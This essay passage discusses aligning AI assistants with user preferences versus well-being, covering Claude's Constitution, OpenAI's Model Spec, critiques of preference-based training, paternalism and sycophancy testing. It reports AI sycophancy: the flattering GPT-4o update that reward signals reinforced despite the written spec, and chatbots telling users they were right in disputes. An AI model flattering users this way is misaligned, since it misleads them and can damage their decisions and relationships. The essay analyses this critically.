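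Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes (Reason, 2025).

Many people evidently choose to use a product that makes them feel very slightly worse, at least during an election campaign. They aren't necessarily making a mistake, since they may accept a little anxiety to find out what their cousins are doing or how the campaign is going. In that case, Up and Uh conflict mildly, in the ordinary way. But if they scroll out of habit and wish they didn't, a system that maximises the time they spend serves neither their pleasure nor their considered judgement.

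### Writing the mixture in words

Developers now also describe in ordinary language the values and behaviour they want from their models. Anthropic does this for its assistant in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which it says plays a crucial role in training and takes precedence over its other guidance. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*, Claude is meant under this document to consider users' "immediate desires" as well as their well-being, including "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* adds that Claude considers people's final goals.

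Suppose a man asks for help writing a furious message to his brother, who owes him money. His immediate desire is the message. His final goal is to get the money back, which a furious message may not achieve. His long-term flourishing may depend on staying on speaking terms with his brother. A sensible friend would keep all three in mind, and might help him write a firm message he wouldn't regret sending.

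OpenAI's closest equivalent is the Model Spec, which tells its models to be honest and discourages sycophancy. In its accounts of the GPT-4o episode, the company said it wants ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions while respecting their different values. It also said it places significant weight on people's welfare.

Both companies thus describe a mixture that differs slightly from Armstrong's. "Flourishing" and "welfare" are broader than pleasure and could include the goods on an objective list. Final goals are closer to considered judgements than to choices. These phrases also don't specify how much weight to give well-being relative to preferences. This gives a model the flexibility to weigh the brother's friendship heavily in one conversation and hardly consider well-being when someone wants a spreadsheet fixed, but nobody can tell from the wording how much of a user's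 wishes the model will override.

A written objective also has to influence training before it can affect a model. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update. The written objective was sound on this point, but the reward signals reinforced different behaviour, and no test compared the two. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests of whether models meet them.

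Edelman and colleagues think that even when training works, constitutions and specifications have a weakness, because they let a language model decide what a word like "well-being" means without committing to what a value is. They expect vague principles to fail in new situations and developers to keep patching them. One of their examples is an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

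### The case against aligning AI with preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that training on ratings has another problem besides the ratings' short-sightedness. People work out what they prefer from their reasons and values, but a preference ranking records only the result. A model that knows only the ranking has little basis for predicting what people would prefer when circumstances change. For instance, someone who values honesty because it lets people trust each other may make an exception for a surprise party, and a list of her past choices might not predict that exception.

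The paper concludes that learning a reward function from people suits narrow tasks, where they are willing to rate everything on one scale, but not a general assistant. It proposes instead aligning an AI with the standards of its social role, which everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate. A good tutor, for example, doesn't write a pupil's essay every time the pupil asks. Nor does the tutor need to estimate how much the pupil values learning relative to an evening off, because the standards of tutoring already reflect some balance between what pupils want and what they need.

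This answer is attractive for roles with long traditions. It is less helpful for a system that people use as both a search engine and a confidant, because that role has no settled standard. The negotiators would have to decide how far a good assistant should indulge its users, which is the choice of q in another form.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that 79% never defined values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. It also criticises a growing tendency to replace human raters with language models, which it calls "alignment without humans".

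The percentages probably overstate how far the approach dominates the whole field. The reviewers collected papers that cite four influential studies, mostly about training models on human preferences, so one would expect these papers to rely heavily on preferences. The reviewers also had trouble judging some questions consistently. They report that 53% of the papers treat values as fixed, but pairs of reviewers agreed on that question only 51% of the time. The figure for the use of preferences is more reliable, with about 86% agreement.

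Edelman and colleagues add that repairs to the preference view, such as excluding choices people make because of addiction, face the same difficulty as idealising the depressed man's preferences, because someone has to judge which choices are distorted. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes building such distinctions into richer models of value, so that an assistant might notice that someone asking about health wants energy and joy more than the longest possible life. The paper acknowledges that these models are still mostly theoretical.

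### Who decides what is good for a user?

The opposite worry is paternalism. A company that stops taking users' choices at face value has to decide which ones to discount for hundreds of millions of people. Ratings at least come from many people, whereas a few employees can write a definition of flourishing. Edelman and colleagues criticise preferences but insist that they don't want to impose any single vision of a good life.

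The Kirk trial shows how awkward the choice can be. Suppose a company made its chatbot colder to protect people from wanting it more while liking it less. By the trial's estimate, it would have to give 23 people a colder chatbot for each person it spared this pattern, and on average they would find it less engaging. The trial found no sign that the friendly versions had harmed anyone's health on average either. A lonely woman who enjoys a warm chatbot, and knows perfectly well what it is, could fairly ask why the company should decide that her evenings are a problem. (The answer would be different for someone in a mental health crisis, whom a trial of the general population is badly placed to study.)

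OpenAI's proposal to let users pick their assistant's personality leaves the decision with them. But Kirk and colleagues found that using a friendly chatbot for a month increases people's desire for another one, so the first default a company offers may influence what its users later choose, which is a weak version of the button sorter's problem.

A less intrusive remedy is to keep asking users, but later or with different questions. After several weeks, they know whether the advice worked and whether they still find the jokes funny. Questions about helpfulness also seem safer than questions about charm, since helpfulness ratings in the trial did not fall over time. A company that trained on these answers would still be relying on users' own judgement of what is good for them.

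However, waiting won't correct mistakes that users never discover. Someone whose chatbot told him he was right to fall out with his sister may still think the advice was excellent a month later, because he hasn't spoken to her since. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will fix this, since people return to the models that flatter them, and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release. Such tests can check whether a model tells a user he was right when most people would tell him he was wrong. This doesn't require settling what a good life is, although the majority can also be mistaken.
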